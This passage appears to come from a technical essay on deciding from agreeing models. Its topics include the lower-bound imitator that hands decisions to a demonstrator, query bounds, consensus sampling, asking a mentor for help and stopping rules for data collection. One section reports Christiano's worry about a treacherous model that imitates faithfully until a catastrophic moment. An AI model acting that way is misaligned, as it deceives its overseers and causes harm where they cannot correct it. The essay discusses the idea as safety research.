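A new experiment removes part of it. Suppose the agent offers the person 5 euros to go right, and they now choose each corridor half the time. If people value money in proportion to its amount, the left corridor is worth 5 euros more to this person, so b is 0.2. That rules out the weaker and stronger preferences. The perverse explanation still fits, though, if the agent allows that the person may dislike both money and the left corridor. To exclude it, the agent has to assume something about people that it can't learn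 from their choices, such as that they prefer more money to less.

### Networks that match on the training data

Different neural networks can also make the same predictions on all their training data. In the simplest case, a model predicts a number from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that were always equal in training. The formulas 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then fit every example equally well. If x₁ is later 1 and x₂ is 0, the formulas predict 2, 0 and 1.

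When a linear model has more coefficients than training examples, there are always different sets of coefficients that make the same predictions on every observed input, so the data cannot separate them. Sun and Fong (2026), in *On the design distribution for predictive Bayesian regression*, simulate a case with 400 coefficients and 100 examples. That leaves at least 300 independent directions in which the coefficients can change without affecting any prediction on the observed inputs. Examples with new inputs would remove this freedom, but measuring the same 100 inputs again would not.

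Researchers call a network underspecified if its training data and test scores leave such choices open. In 2022 Alexander D'Amour and others reported that networks with nearly equal scores on ordinary test images could differ much more under other conditions, for example when a medical image came from a type of camera missing from the training data. Such networks usually differ because of their random starting weights or the order of their training examples, neither of which is evidence about the new camera.

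This kind of disagreement is useful to an agent that can collect data from the new conditions, because it shows which data to collect. If the agent can only collect more data from the old conditions, the disagreement may last as long as the one about the tank.

### Two models that are equally wrong

When every model is wrong, the odds between them can swing back and forth instead of staying constant. Suppose the lamp is fair, but the agent considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of red. Each red multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5, and each green divides them by 1.5. If the odds start even, then after n pulls they are 1.5 to the power D, where D is the number of reds minus the number of greens.

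Nothing pulls D back toward zero, and its typical size after n pulls is √n. After 100 pulls, typical odds are about 58 to 1 for one hypothesis or the other, and the agent has a 27% chance of being more than 99% sure of one of them. After 10,000 pulls, that chance is 91%. But D returns to zero infinitely often, with an infinite average wait between returns, so however sure the agent becomes, it will at some point favor the other hypothesis.

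Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. As Liang explains it, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose distributions are closest to the true one by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If one hypothesis is closest, the agent becomes certain of it. If the true probability of red is ⅔ and the candidates are 0.5 and 0.8, for example, the agent becomes certain of 0.8, which is closer by about 0.008 nats per pull. If two are equally close, as 0.4 and 0.6 are to a fair lamp's 0.5, their combined probability approaches 1, but the split between them need not converge.

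An agent that waits for its models to agree would probably not wait long here. For most of a long run, nearly all the models drawn from the posterior would be copies of the same wrong hypothesis, and the agent would act on whichever wrong hypothesis was ahead. Adding the hypothesis that the lamp is fair solves this problem. That hypothesis gains 0.02 nats per pull over each of the others and leads them by 99 to 1 after roughly 225 pulls on average. Adding hypotheses about the lamp would not help with the tank.

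### Agreement that comes from leaving something out

An ensemble can also agree about the tank only because none of its members includes corrosion. If an ensemble omits a testable hypothesis that is true, its forecasts will eventually fail, and the agent can notice. But omitting an untestable hypothesis never causes a bad forecast, so an ensemble without corrosion predicts the lamp exactly as well as one that includes it.

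The simulation by Sun and Fong contains an example. They study a method that approximates a posterior by repeatedly simulating future data and updating the coefficients. When they drew the simulated inputs only from the 100 observed ones, the result differed from the exact posterior. Every run starts with each coefficient at its prior mean of zero, and no simulated observation can move the estimates in directions that the inputs do not constrain. The runs therefore all end at zero in those directions, although the exact posterior there is as wide as the prior.

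A theorem in *Stable but Hidden* (Sevi and Laulainen, 2026) covers the case where researchers have measured materials containing each of two elements, but none containing both. Let x_A and x_B be the shares of the two elements in a material. The product x_A × x_B is zero for every material in the data, so adding any multiple λ of it to a model's formula does not change the model's fit. The added term changes predictions only for materials that contain both elements.

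Suppose a formula without this term predicts an activity of 10 for a half-and-half mixture, where the product is 0.25. If λ could be anything from −8 to 8, the true activity could be anything from 8 to 12. Sevi and Laulainen prove that no method using only the existing data can guarantee a smaller error than guessing the middle of the possible range, even if the rest of the formula is known exactly. Yet if every member of an ensemble omits the extra term and shares the rest of the formula, they all predict 10 and their disagreement is zero.

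They then tested whether disagreement predicts error on real measurements of catalysts. The data covered four systems of six elements each, with about 2,200 compositions per system, for 60 pairs of elements in total. For each pair, they trained models only on catalysts that lacked at least one of the two elements, then measured the models' errors on catalysts with both. Different learning methods largely agreed on which pairs were hard to predict, but ensemble disagreement didn't identify those pairs. Its rank correlation with the error was −0.03, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. The strong relation that initially appeared was gone after they removed an overlap between the models that supplied the disagreement and those that supplied the errors.

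A correlation near zero means that the ensembles didn't disagree more about the harder pairs, though they may still have disagreed. The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than the theorem, which describes complete agreement, and most of the evidence comes from one kind of material. Still, the result is a problem for an agent that relies on disagreement to find out which hypotheses its data can't separate.

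A few measurements of the missing combinations helped a great deal. With 20 random measurements per pair, about 3% of the catalysts containing both elements, the ranking of hard pairs carried over to other systems with a correlation of up to 0.54. To improve the predictions themselves, Sevi and Laulainen added six terms that vanish whenever either element is absent, and fitted them to measurements of 15 catalysts containing both. The median squared error was 25% lower than with six general-purpose terms. Two rules for choosing the 15 catalysts gave almost identical results, so the choice of catalysts mattered much less than whether the model could represent the missing interaction.

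In a second dataset they instead deleted existing measurements of materials with both elements. This made the models worse at ranking materials by stability for 27 of 30 element pairs, and usually did more harm than deleting the same number of other measurements. The median drop in rank correlation was small, at 0.023.

This repair works because chemists can make a material that contains both elements. In the sealed tank example, adding the missing hypothesis would only replace false agreement with disagreement that no pull of the lever could remove.

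## Does an agent that acts only on agreement eventually stop asking?

An agent that acts only where its models agree will ask for help less and less often, as long as each answer provides evidence about whatever the models disagree on. If the answers provide no such evidence, as with the sealed tank, the agent may keep asking forever.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) contains the clearest positive result. Its agent imitates a demonstrator, such as a human expert, by trying to choose actions with the same probabilities, and it can hand any decision to the demonstrator. In earlier theory, the environment restarted after every episode, so a learner that crashed its car began the next episode with an undamaged one. This paper allows no restarts, even in training, so a single mistake can affect everything that follows.

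### Acting on the lowest probability

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability. Given everything that has happened so far, a model assigns a probability to each possible action. At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior probability. It keeps a model if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that model and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, which is a small number.
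2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it.
3. It takes an action with these lowest probabilities. They add up to less than 1 if the kept models disagree, and with the leftover probability, θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose.
4. If the demonstrator chose, it updates the posterior with Bayes' rule. Its own actions leave the posterior unchanged.

Cohen and colleagues adapted the minimum over credible models from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, where the agent pursues a reward instead of copying someone.

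### Two models and two actions

Suppose the demonstrator either pulls the lever or leaves it alone. The imitator has two equally probable models, α is 0.01, and model A is true.

| | Pull | Leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Lowest probability | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.7, so the imitator asks with probability 0.3. Including the choices the demonstrator makes when asked, the probability of a pull is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.61, and the probability of leaving the lever alone is 0.39. Neither is more than 1.3 times what it would be if the demonstrator made every choice. In general, while the true model is on the kept list, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator, so the imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator never takes.

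If the imitator asks and the demonstrator pulls, the posterior of model A rises from 50% to 64%. The imitator still asks with probability 0.3 at the next step, because it keeps both models until B's posterior falls below 1%. It then drops B and never asks again. Each answer shifts the log odds towards A by 0.18 nats on average, so reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes about 25 answers, or a little over 80 steps.

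An unlucky run of answers could make the agent drop A instead. It would then copy B forever, because it would no longer ask for the answers that could correct it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of ever dropping the true model is at most α/w, where w is that model's prior probability. Here this bound is 0.01/0.5, or 2%. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true model's posterior never rises on average. The inverse starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w.

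### How quickly the questions become rare

For any number of models, the main theorem limits the probabilities of asking over the imitator's whole life:

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

Here θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, |A| is the number of actions, and the sum runs over infinitely many steps.

Because the right-hand side is finite, the imitator can't keep asking at a constant rate. Asking with probability 1% at every step would add a millionth to the sum each time, and the sum would eventually pass any limit. But the theorem allows infinitely many questions. If θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6. The imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps. By then it would be asking only about once in 1,000 steps, but the total would keep growing without limit.

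The θₜ in the sum is cubed because the imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it asks. If it saw the choice at every step, the expected sum of θₜ² would be finite, because every model that stayed on the kept list would have to converge to the truth. Since it asks with probability θₜ, each term gains a third factor of θₜ.

The theorem assumes that the problem is realizable, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy is on the imitator's list. The list can be countably infinite, so it can include every computer program. Cohen and colleagues admit that real demonstrators often will not match any model on the list, and they leave that case to later work.

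The designer must also set α a few orders of magnitude below w. The limit on asking holds for any α, so an imitator with too large an α also asks less and less, but it may have dropped the true model. A low rate of asking is therefore reassuring only if α is small enough, and Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating w. Lowering α also weakens the bound on asking. If the designer reduces α in proportion to w, halving w makes the bound about 16 times as large.

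### Restaurants for fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a small simulated job. The demonstrator works for a travel agency with three clients who sometimes want a restaurant. For each request, she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Her probability of saying yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the choice. Three clients and four choices make twelve probabilities, each with three possible values, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 models.

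A client quits if the recommendations so far are over 100 times more probable under some other set of probabilities than under the client's own. A client who always wants a feature quits the first time a recommendation leaves it out.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds, and no client quit. A client makes a request in three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked a question about roughly 4% of the requests.

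The theorem's bound for this example is enormous. There are 17 actions, the 16 combinations of answers and doing nothing. If all models have the same prior probability, the bound is

17 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) × 10⁴² ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰.

The actual sum of cubes averages at most about 487, since θₜ³ is never larger than θₜ. An imitator could ask at each of its first 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps without violating the bound. The theorem therefore guarantees that asking eventually becomes rare, but only the experiment shows that this can happen within a useful time.

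A rough calculation explains the 487 questions. Suppose the true probability of a feature is 2/3 and a rival model says 1/3. Each answer either doubles or halves the odds against the rival, and on average it adds a third of a doubling. Reaching odds of 10¹⁴ to 1 takes 46.5 doublings, or about 140 answers. Three clients would need about 420 answers, plus some more because the imitator has to wait for the slowest of each client's features.

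By this reasoning, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of 1/α, whereas the bound grows with the cube of 1/α. Raising α to 10⁻⁸ would cut the number of answers from about 140 to 80 per client. The chance of ever losing the true model would still be at most 1 in 200, compared with about 1 in 190 million at the original setting.

Cohen and colleagues also give an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had made every choice. This limit is weak too, because with the numbers from the restaurant example it falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10 to the power of −3 × 10¹⁹.

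### Models that are wrong only once

The number of questions the agent asks depends on how many wrong models each answer rules out. Suppose there are 1,024 models that each predict a single action with certainty. If half of the remaining models are wrong at each question, the agent needs ten answers to find the true one. If each wrong model makes only one mistake, at a step where all the others are right, the agent needs 1,023 answers.

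Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a harder version of the problem in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), Cohen's forum post about the paper. A treacherous model might predict the demonstrator perfectly until a moment when a wrong action would be catastrophic. Christiano said he would not be surprised if the true model took 100 more bits to describe than the treacherous one. If the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w, the extra 100 bits multiply the number of questions by 2¹⁰⁰.

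Cohen replied that the treacherous model should be the longer of the two, since it has to compute both the right answer and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a different rule for a deterministic demonstrator who chooses between two actions. The agent acts only if the models favouring one action outweigh those favouring the other by more than the total prior weight of all malign models. Christiano agreed that this settles the issue of how many questions the agent asks in that setting. But he thought there was a significant probability that the malign models outweigh the true one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the rule impractical.

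Computation is a more immediate obstacle. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose this imitator as a safeguard for language models trained by reinforcement learning. They call it an open question how to approximate the imitator with a practical amount of computation. They think an ensemble might help, but hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover every important region of the posterior.

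### Why noise and unmet situations do no harm

The imitator compares the models' probabilities, not actions sampled from them, so noise doesn't keep it asking. If every kept model gives a pull a probability of 0.5, the lowest probability for each of the two actions is 0.5. These add up to 1, so the imitator never asks and picks either action with equal probability.

The imitator also doesn't need to decide which action is better. If the expert is split evenly between two actions, the imitator only has to learn that the split is even. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that asks a noisy expert for labels and does try to name the expert's most likely answer. The paper's upper bound on the number of questions includes every round in which the expert's two most likely answers have nearly equal probabilities.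 If the expert is always split evenly, the bound allows a question in every round.

Disagreement about situations that never come up is also harmless. Suppose two of the restaurant models differ only in their predictions for the third client. When the first client writes, both models give the same probabilities, so they give the imitator no reason to ask. If the third client never writes, the imitator never learns which model is right and never has to ask.

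### When the answer reveals nothing

Asking becomes rare only because the imitator learns from the answers. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses a similar rule with models that stay fixed. Its algorithm draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities for it. If it rejects R candidates in a row, it abstains.

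With models A and B from the lever example, s = 1 and R = 1, this algorithm abstains 30% of the time, the same rate at which the imitator first asks. The imitator drops B after about 25 answers, but this algorithm's models are fixed, so its rate stays at 30%. Raising R to 5 lowers the abstention rate to 0.24%, but the guarantee then allows up to five times the risk of the safest model. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. If the smallest probabilities for each output add up to only 0.001, the algorithm abstains 99% of the time even with R = 10.

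An agent that updates its models can get stuck in the same way if the answers it gets don't help it choose between them. Suppose it applies the imitator's rule to whether the next pull will corrode the tank. One hypothesis gives corrosion a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0. Each outcome has a lowest probability of 0 across the two hypotheses, so the agent asks at every step.

The demonstrator can't see into the tank either, so her choices have the same probabilities under both hypotheses and the agent's odds never change. The sum of θₜ³ grows by 1 at every step and eventually exceeds any bound. If the hypotheses were less extreme, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the agent would still ask with probability 0.8 forever.

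This doesn't contradict the theorem. The proof only works if the demonstrator's answers are evidence about what the models disagree about. The imitator's models disagree about what she will do, and asking her produces an example of it. When the hypotheses disagree about the tank, asking still produces only a choice about the lever, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the tank.

The original imitator wouldn't get stuck on this machine, because it has no hypotheses about the tank. It would learn how often the demonstrator pulls the lever, then pull it equally often and hardly ever ask. If her pulls corrode the tank, the imitator's pulls will corrode it too.

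### What an informed adviser would add

An adviser who knows something about the tank can give answers that again depend on which hypothesis is true. Suppose an engineer has inspected the tank, and such inspections are right 90% of the time. If she reports corrosion, the agent's odds on corrosion go from even to 9 to 1. If three engineers inspect the tank independently and all report corrosion, the odds are 729 to 1, and with α = 0.01 the agent can drop the other hypothesis.

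If the agent asked the same engineer three times, she would repeat her verdict and the odds would stay at 9 to 1, below the 99 to 1 the agent needs. An agent that relied on her alone would never stop asking, even though she is informed.

The agent can also benefit from her knowledge without learning anything about the tank. If she leaves the lever alone because of what she saw, an agent that imitates her learns to leave it alone too. The agent can't observe corrosion, but it can observe her behaviour and learn to predict that instead.

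In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) analyse an agent that never observes how dangerous an action was and learns only what a mentor would do. They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. In their proof, the possible situations fall into many sections, and the right action in one section gives no information about the others. The agent asks too rarely to cover them all, so it often has to guess.

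The imitator's theorem is compatible with this result because its bound depends on the true model's prior probability. More sections allow more possible mentors, so some mentors must have very small priors, which make the bound very large.

Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by adding assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and an action that the mentor takes in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. Their agent asks at random times and whenever a situation is too unlike those in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. As the run gets longer, its rate of asking goes to zero, and so does the gap between its chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents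 that must also earn a high reward while their actions permanently change the environment.

The rate of questions may fall slowly. In the 2024 result, the limit on the number of questions in T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit over a million steps allows questions at up to 10% of steps with one feature and 72% with ten.

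Both guarantees are relative to the mentor, so if she doesn't know about the corrosion and pulls the lever, an agent that copies her perfectly also corrodes the tank. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) covers robots that request help when an ensemble of policies disagrees. It similarly notes that corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the relevant failures. Plaut and colleagues conclude that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

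## How can an agent tell that more data will not help?

More data will not help once no observation or series of observations available to the agent would improve its decision enough to be worth making. An agent that checks only whether its models disagree can't recognise this point. Its models disagree about the sealed tank as much after a million pulls as before the first, although the agent could have worked out in advance that pulling would teach it nothing about the tank.

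### The most an agent can expect to learn

The expected information gains from a series of observations can't add up to more than the agent's initial uncertainty. If M is the true model and Y₁ to Yₙ are the observations, the chain rule of information gives

I(M; Y₁) + I(M; Y₂ | Y₁) + … + I(M; Yₙ | Y₁ … Yₙ₋₁) = I(M; Y₁ … Yₙ) ≤ H(M)

The expected information gains from successive observations, each measured given the earlier ones, add up to at most the entropy of the prior, because data can't be expected to remove more uncertainty than there was. *Contextual Information-Directed Sampling* (2022) uses this argument to bound how much an agent can learn about the best policy. *Bandit Convex Optimization* (2015) notes that the bound is log K for K possibilities.

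With 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, for example, the limit is 10 bits, so on average at most 1,000 observations can have an expected gain of 0.01 bits or more. The number may be much smaller, and noise can't raise the average above 1,000. If the agent always makes the most informative observation available, its expected gain will eventually fall below any threshold.

The limit also holds for unidentifiable hypotheses. Suppose the lamp shows red with probability 0.5 or 0.8, the tank either corrodes or does not, and all four combinations are equally likely. The prior entropy is 2 bits. Watching the lamp can provide at most 1 bit, so the expected gain from each further observation goes to zero while the models still disagree by 1 bit about the tank. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) derives the general result that, with enough data, the information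 gained approaches the prior entropy of the question the data can answer.

If the hypotheses form a continuum, such as every possible brightness, no finite entropy caps the total information gained, but the total grows slowly. With d smooth parameters that the data can identify, the plausible range for each narrows in proportion to 1/√n after n observations, and narrowing a range by a factor of √n yields ½ ln n nats. The total is therefore about (d/2) ln n plus a constant, and the next observation adds about d/(2n). With ten parameters and 1,000 observations, the next observation adds about 0.005 nats.

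*Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) uses this growth to measure how many dimensions the data effectively inform. In the earlier example, each reading depends only on the sum of the lamp's light and stray light. There are two unknowns, but the total grows like ½ ln n, as it would with one unknown.

When the hypotheses form a continuum, the information gain never reaches zero, so the agent has to decide how small the gain must be before it stops. That threshold depends on what the agent would do with the information, since 0.005 nats may matter a great deal for one decision and not at all for another.

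### What the truth is worth, and what the lamp is worth

Suppose there is a 20% chance that pulling the lever corrodes the tank. The agent gets 10 if it pulls and the tank is safe, −100 if it pulls and the tank corrodes, and 0 if it leaves the lever alone. Pulling is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, so the agent should leave the lever alone.

If the agent could learn whether the tank is safe before choosing, it would pull only in the 80% of cases where it is safe and get 10 each time, for an average of 8 across all cases. The value of perfect information is this average minus the best average the agent can get now. That difference is also 8, so the agent should give up at most 8 for a certain answer.

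Now suppose the agent can light the lamp with a test button that doesn't affect the tank. Whatever colours it sees, the chance of corrosion stays at 20% and leaving the lever alone remains the best choice. Watching the lamp is worth 0, even if it is free and the agent knows nothing about the lamp. (If certain lamps and tanks went together, as in the factory example, the colours could be worth something.)

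The value of perfect information can therefore justify stopping, but it can't justify continuing. If it is below the cost of the cheapest observation, the agent can stop without further calculation. If it is high, the agent still has to work out what its own observations can reveal. An agent that kept watching the lamp because an answer would be worth 8 would never stop.

### A sensor that pays for a while

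If the agent has a sensor, it can take readings through the tank wall. Each reading costs 1 and is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. A reading of "safe" divides the odds of corrosion by 4, and a reading of "corrosion" multiplies them by 4. The agent should pull only if the chance of corrosion is below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

| Readings so far | Chance of corrosion | Best choice without more readings | Value of exactly one more reading |
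| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Corrosion" leads by one | 50% | Leave the lever, 0 | 0 |
| None, or equal numbers | 20% | Leave the lever, 0 | 2.4 |
| "Safe" leads by one | 5.9% | Pull, 3.5 | 2.8 |
| "Safe" leads by two | 1.5% | Pull, 8.3 | 0 |

At the start, a reading is worth more than it costs, because a "safe" result would change the decision. After one "safe" reading, another is worth even more, because a "corrosion" result would now stop the agent from making a bad pull. Once there are two more "safe" readings than "corrosion" readings, no single reading can change the decision. Two "corrosion" readings in a row could, but that possibility is worth only 0.6, which is less than the cost of the first reading. The agent should then pull, although it still gives corrosion a probability of 1.5%.

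The best rule is to keep taking readings until one kind outnumbers the other by two. This takes 2.9 readings on average and yields 3.4 after subtracting their cost.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that, under the best policy for decisions of this kind, the expected number of observations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of an observation. They were studying programs that simulate possible moves before choosing one, where each simulation has a cost. For the sensor, this limit is 8 readings, and it would be 80 if each reading cost 0.1.

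The limit applies to the average. About 1% of the time, the readings keep alternating and the agent is still undecided after eight of them. By then it has spent as much as perfect information was worth at the start, but it should still continue, because only future costs and benefits matter.

Sometimes there is also a fixed limit on how many samples are worth taking. Hay and colleagues consider a choice between an option with a known success rate and one whose rate could initially be anything from 0 to 1. If success is worth 1 and each sample costs c, the best policy never takes more than 1/(4c) − 3 samples. When c is 0.001, the limit is 247 samples, even if the two options are exactly tied.

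### Looking one step ahead

Finding the best rule requires planning for every possible sequence of readings, which is rarely feasible outside small examples. A common shortcut is to check whether one more observation, followed by an immediate decision, would be worth taking. In the sensor example, an agent at 50% stops under this one-step rule because one reading can't change its decision. This is a mistake. The best policy is to continue, because a "safe" reading would bring the agent back to 20%, where further readings are worth taking.

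| Rule | Expected payoff after the cost of readings |
| --- | --- |
| Take no readings | 0 |
| Best fixed number of readings (two) | 2.3 |
| Look one step ahead | 3.1 |
| Best possible rule | 3.4 |

Looking two steps ahead doesn't correct the mistake. From 50%, the first reading costs 1 and gives the agent an even chance of reaching 20%, where one more reading yields 1.4 after its cost. The expected total is −0.3. It becomes positive, at 0.3, only when the agent looks three steps ahead.

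Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule continues, the best policy continues too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. They also prove that stopping is right if the rule would still stop whatever the agent observed next. At 50% this condition fails, because one "safe" reading would make the rule continue. In *Learning to select computations* (2017), the value of a computation therefore includes the benefit of continuing optimally afterwards.

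*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies one-step stopping to searches for the best setting of an expensive system, such as the training settings of a classifier. The search stops when no untried setting has an expected improvement greater than the cost of trying it. To compare the two, the user has to put them in the same units. For example, a user willing to spend 1,000 seconds to gain one percentage point (0.01) of accuracy values each second at 0.00001.

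Xie and colleagues prove that, with suitable methods for choosing the next setting, the rule does at least as well on average as stopping after the first trial. This modest guarantee assumes that the agent's probabilities are right. The rule ranked among the best three of seven stopping rules on 21 to 28 of 35 tuning tasks, depending on the cost and the search method. It ended 584 of 600 runs before a cap of 200 trials. But simpler rules that stop once the best result no longer improves did better on two of three image datasets in a separate benchmark.

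Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, studied searches that can pause and resume the training of each candidate. They split the value of another training step into its immediate gain minus its cost, and an option value, which comes from the later steps it might make worthwhile. A rule that looks only one step ahead stops when the cost exceeds the immediate gain, which is premature if the option value is larger than that loss.

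In small cases with three candidates and two remaining steps, where the best policy was computed exactly, the one-step stopping rule was optimal 72.5% of the time. In 89.8% of cases, it lost less than the penalty for one step. Most of the loss occurred when the penalty was low, where there is more to gain from continuing. A two-step lookahead correction recovered 99.2% of the loss.

These figures assume that the agent's model is correct. On recorded training runs, the two-step correction gave a significant gain in only 2 of 21 combinations of benchmark and cost, and a significant loss in 3. Giving the model more ways to learn about one candidate from another raised the one-step rule's average payoff. Improving the model may therefore be more worthwhile than looking further ahead.

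### Rules that watch for stability

Many practical rules don't calculate value at all. They stop when new data have stopped changing the model. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker (2009), in *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions*, compare the labels that successive versions of a classifier give to 2,000 examples, which need no human labels. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

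kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which matters when one label is common. Two spam filters that each mark a random 5% of messages agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa is 0. Learning stops when the average kappa over the last three pairs of successive versions exceeds 0.99.

On 11 text tasks, this rule stopped after 2,152 labels on average, compared with 28,509 in the full datasets. The average F-measure, a score from 0 to 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms, was 81.7 with the rule and 81.3 with all the labels. The rule did worse than full labelling at recognising names of DNA in biomedical text, scoring 82.4 compared with 84.3. But it avoided the failures of a rival rule that stops when the model's confidence falls. The rival used all 56,000 labels on one spam dataset, and on a set of newsgroup posts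 it stopped after 181 labels with a score of 18.

*Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions* (Bloodgood and Grothendieck, 2013) explains part of this success. If the kappa between two versions of a classifier exceeds T, their F-measures can differ by at most 4(1 − T)/T on a scale from 0 to 1. For T = 0.99, that is about 4 points out of 100. This limits only the change between neighbouring versions, so both could still be far from the best possible classifier.

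Ishibashi and Hino measure stability in the posterior instead of the predictions. They prove that the expected error can't change by more than a certain function of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new posteriors. For a small divergence D, this limit is roughly √(2D) times the error's full range. A divergence of 0.005 nats still allows a change of about 10% of that range, so the limit is too loose to compare directly with the cost of a label. Their rule instead divides the limit by its size early in training and stops when the ratio falls below a threshold.

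The ratio's correlation with the real error was above 0.9 in all but one test. For the simpler models, the same threshold stopped learning at similar points on different datasets. With neural networks, however, the ratio levelled off near 0.2. A threshold of 0.2 worked, but with 0.15 or 0.1 the learner never stopped.

In the tank example, both stability rules would stop data collection once the lamp's part of the model had settled, because looking at the lamp never changes the agent's 20% probability of corrosion. But they would also stop it if the agent had become certain that the tank was safe. Stability shows only that the data are no longer changing the agent's beliefs, so the agent has to check separately whether those beliefs are good enough to act on.

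### Budgets and the price of a mistake

An agent with a fixed data budget always stops, and sometimes a fixed budget is the right rule. Suppose the agent wants to estimate the brightness of a lamp with known noise variance s², and is penalized c for each reading plus the square of its final error. The expected total penalty is s²/n + cn, which is smallest at n = s/√c. With s = 1 and c = 0.0001, the agent should take 100 readings, whatever those readings show. If s were actually 10, the best number would be 1,000, and stopping at 100 would make the expected penalty about five times the minimum.

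Fixed budgets do worse when the agent can tell from its data how much more it needs, as with the sensor. Vu and colleagues compared the one-step rule with two published search methods that always used 300 training steps. The fixed-budget methods found better settings, but they used between 39 and 292 more steps on average. After a penalty for those steps was subtracted, the one-step rule did significantly better than each method in 20 of 21 comparisons.

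*Hitting the Target* (Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues, 2021) is the largest comparison of rules for when to stop labelling. It tested 13 rules on nine datasets, and only six of them stopped every time in the main experiments. A rule that requires the classifier to be almost certain about every remaining example stopped in 11% of runs, and noisy labels alone can keep such a rule from stopping. The rule that stops once predictions stabilise always stopped in the main experiments, close to where accuracy levelled off, but with neural networks it failed to stop on one dataset.

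Pullar-Strecker and colleagues then put a price on each result:

cost = (1 − accuracy) × (price of a mistake) × (number of predictions) + (price of a label) × (number of labels)

In one scenario, a classifier reads 336,000 mammograms, each mistake costs $10,742 and each label costs $13.60, so one percentage point of accuracy is worth about $36 million, or 2.7 million labels. In another, an advertiser makes 2,000 predictions, each mistake costs $20 and each label costs $1, so a percentage point is worth 400 labels. Rules that stop labeling late did best on the mammograms, while rules that stop as soon as accuracy levels off did best for the advertiser.

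A single stability threshold can't suit both a task where mistakes are serious and one where they are minor, because it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) concluded that the decision about when to stop can't be separated from the cost function.

Recent stopping rules often still ignore the cost of labels. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) stops labelling when the selected examples no longer look informative, judging by how smoothly the model represents them. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026) stops when its last few estimates of a failure probability differ by no more than a set tolerance. The survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) notes that traditional rules assume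 every label costs the same, which isn't true when language models supply some of them. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) instead lets the learner abstain on inputs whose labels are nearly random, so that it doesn't use its labels on noise.

### When "nothing left to gain" is wrong

Two observations can be valuable together even if each is worthless alone. Suppose an inspector's report on the tank is in code, and the agent can buy the report for 1 and the code book for 1. Neither alone changes the agent's estimate of the chance of corrosion, so an agent following the one-step rule buys neither. Together they reveal whether the tank is corroded, which is worth 8, for a profit of 6.

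Total information is still limited here, but the gains don't shrink steadily. The agent learns nothing from whichever item it gets first and everything from the other. An expected gain of zero from the next observation shows that more data will not help only if all further observations are of the same kind and independent once the true model is known, like repeated pulls. An agent with several kinds of observation should also check combinations, starting with those where one result is needed to interpret another.

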